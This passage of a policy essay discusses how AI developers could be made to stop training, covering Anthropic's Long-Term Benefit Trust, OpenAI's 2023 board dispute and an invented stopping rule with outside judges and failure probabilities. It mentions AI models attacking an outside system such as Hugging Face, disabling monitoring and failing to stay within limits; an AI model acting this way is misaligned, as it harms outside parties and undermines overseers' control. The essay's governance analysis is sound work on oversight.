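A developer also faces some pressure to stop. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed its shares, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A company that recruits on its reputation for safety has to take such criticism seriously. But people who leave in protest also give up their influence over its decisions.

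Anthropic designed its governance to resist financial pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

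In April 2026, Anthropic also let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, so the Trust could learn about a danger from someone other than management. The Trust has less power over the safety policy. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The trustees can refuse to approve a risk report that relies heavily on what rivals are doing, but the policy does not let them veto a change to that rule.

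OpenAI's history suggests that formal power may not be enough to stop a developer. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, which had no duty to maximise profit, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Although that dispute was not about whether to stop building AI, trustees who wanted to stop Anthropic would need many of its staff to agree, because those who disagreed could take their work to a rival.

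### What a usable stopping condition would look like

A usable condition would let outsiders check whether a developer had met it and would specify what the developer should do next. This is an invented example.

| Part of the condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | Two models in a row show a serious failure that the developer did not predict, such as attacking an outside system or disabling monitoring. Alternatively, the developer fails for a year to persuade the judges that it can contain the risk from its next model |
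| Judges | Three outside evaluators, whom the Trust appoints and the developer does not pay. Two of the three can decide |
| Deadline | The judges report within 60 days of each model finishing training, and the developer trains nothing more capable until they do |
| Next step | The developer stops training more capable models, publishes the evidence, and turns to advocacy and public alignment research |

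The developer would give the judges its predictions before training began. It would have to estimate how often each failure would occur, because otherwise it could pass the test by listing every failure imaginable. A developer that predicted frequent attacks on outside systems would also have to explain why it was training the model.

Under this rule, the attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as OpenAI's first unpredicted failure. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its limits might have counted as the second, unless OpenAI had predicted it after the attack. The rule could therefore have required OpenAI to stop in the autumn of 2026.

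Requiring two failures in a row makes false alarms less likely but misses some real dangers. Suppose that when a developer's safety methods are sound, each model has a 10% chance of an unpredicted serious failure, and when they are falling behind, the chance is 60%. If the results for different models are independent, then over four models:

| Rule | Chance of stopping if the methods are sound | Chance of stopping if they are falling behind |
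|---|---|---|
| Stop after one failure | 34% | 97% |
| Stop after two in a row | 3% | 65% |

Someone who thinks a catastrophe is much worse than an unnecessary stop should prefer the stricter rule, especially if there may not be time for four more models. Neither rule helps if dangerous models behave well until late. The one-year limit is meant for that case, because it makes the developer show that it can contain the risk instead of waiting for judges to find a failure.

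The last step follows Carlsmith's suggestion for Anthropic and gives the developer something to do after it stops. It could keep selling access to existing models if the judges considered them safe enough, and promise not to sell its models or training methods to a rival. It could also set money aside while it had plenty. A tenth of what Anthropic raised from its share sale would pay 1,000 researchers $1 million a year each for about eight years, not counting chips. The developer's advocacy would be most valuable in the first few months, while its knowledge of the frontier was still current.

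The developer would also have to make the condition hard to remove. It could require the Trust's consent to any change and a year's notice before a weaker version took effect. Under those rules, Anthropic would have had to announce its plan to drop its pause commitment a year ahead and obey the commitment until the year was up.

A government could do more than a trust to make a developer stop. Johnson reports that Amodei favours blocking the training or release of models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards developers for making their technology safer. Amodei suggests that Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted. A company could not change that rule by itself, and it could no longer cite its American rivals as a reason to continue, because the rule would bind them too.
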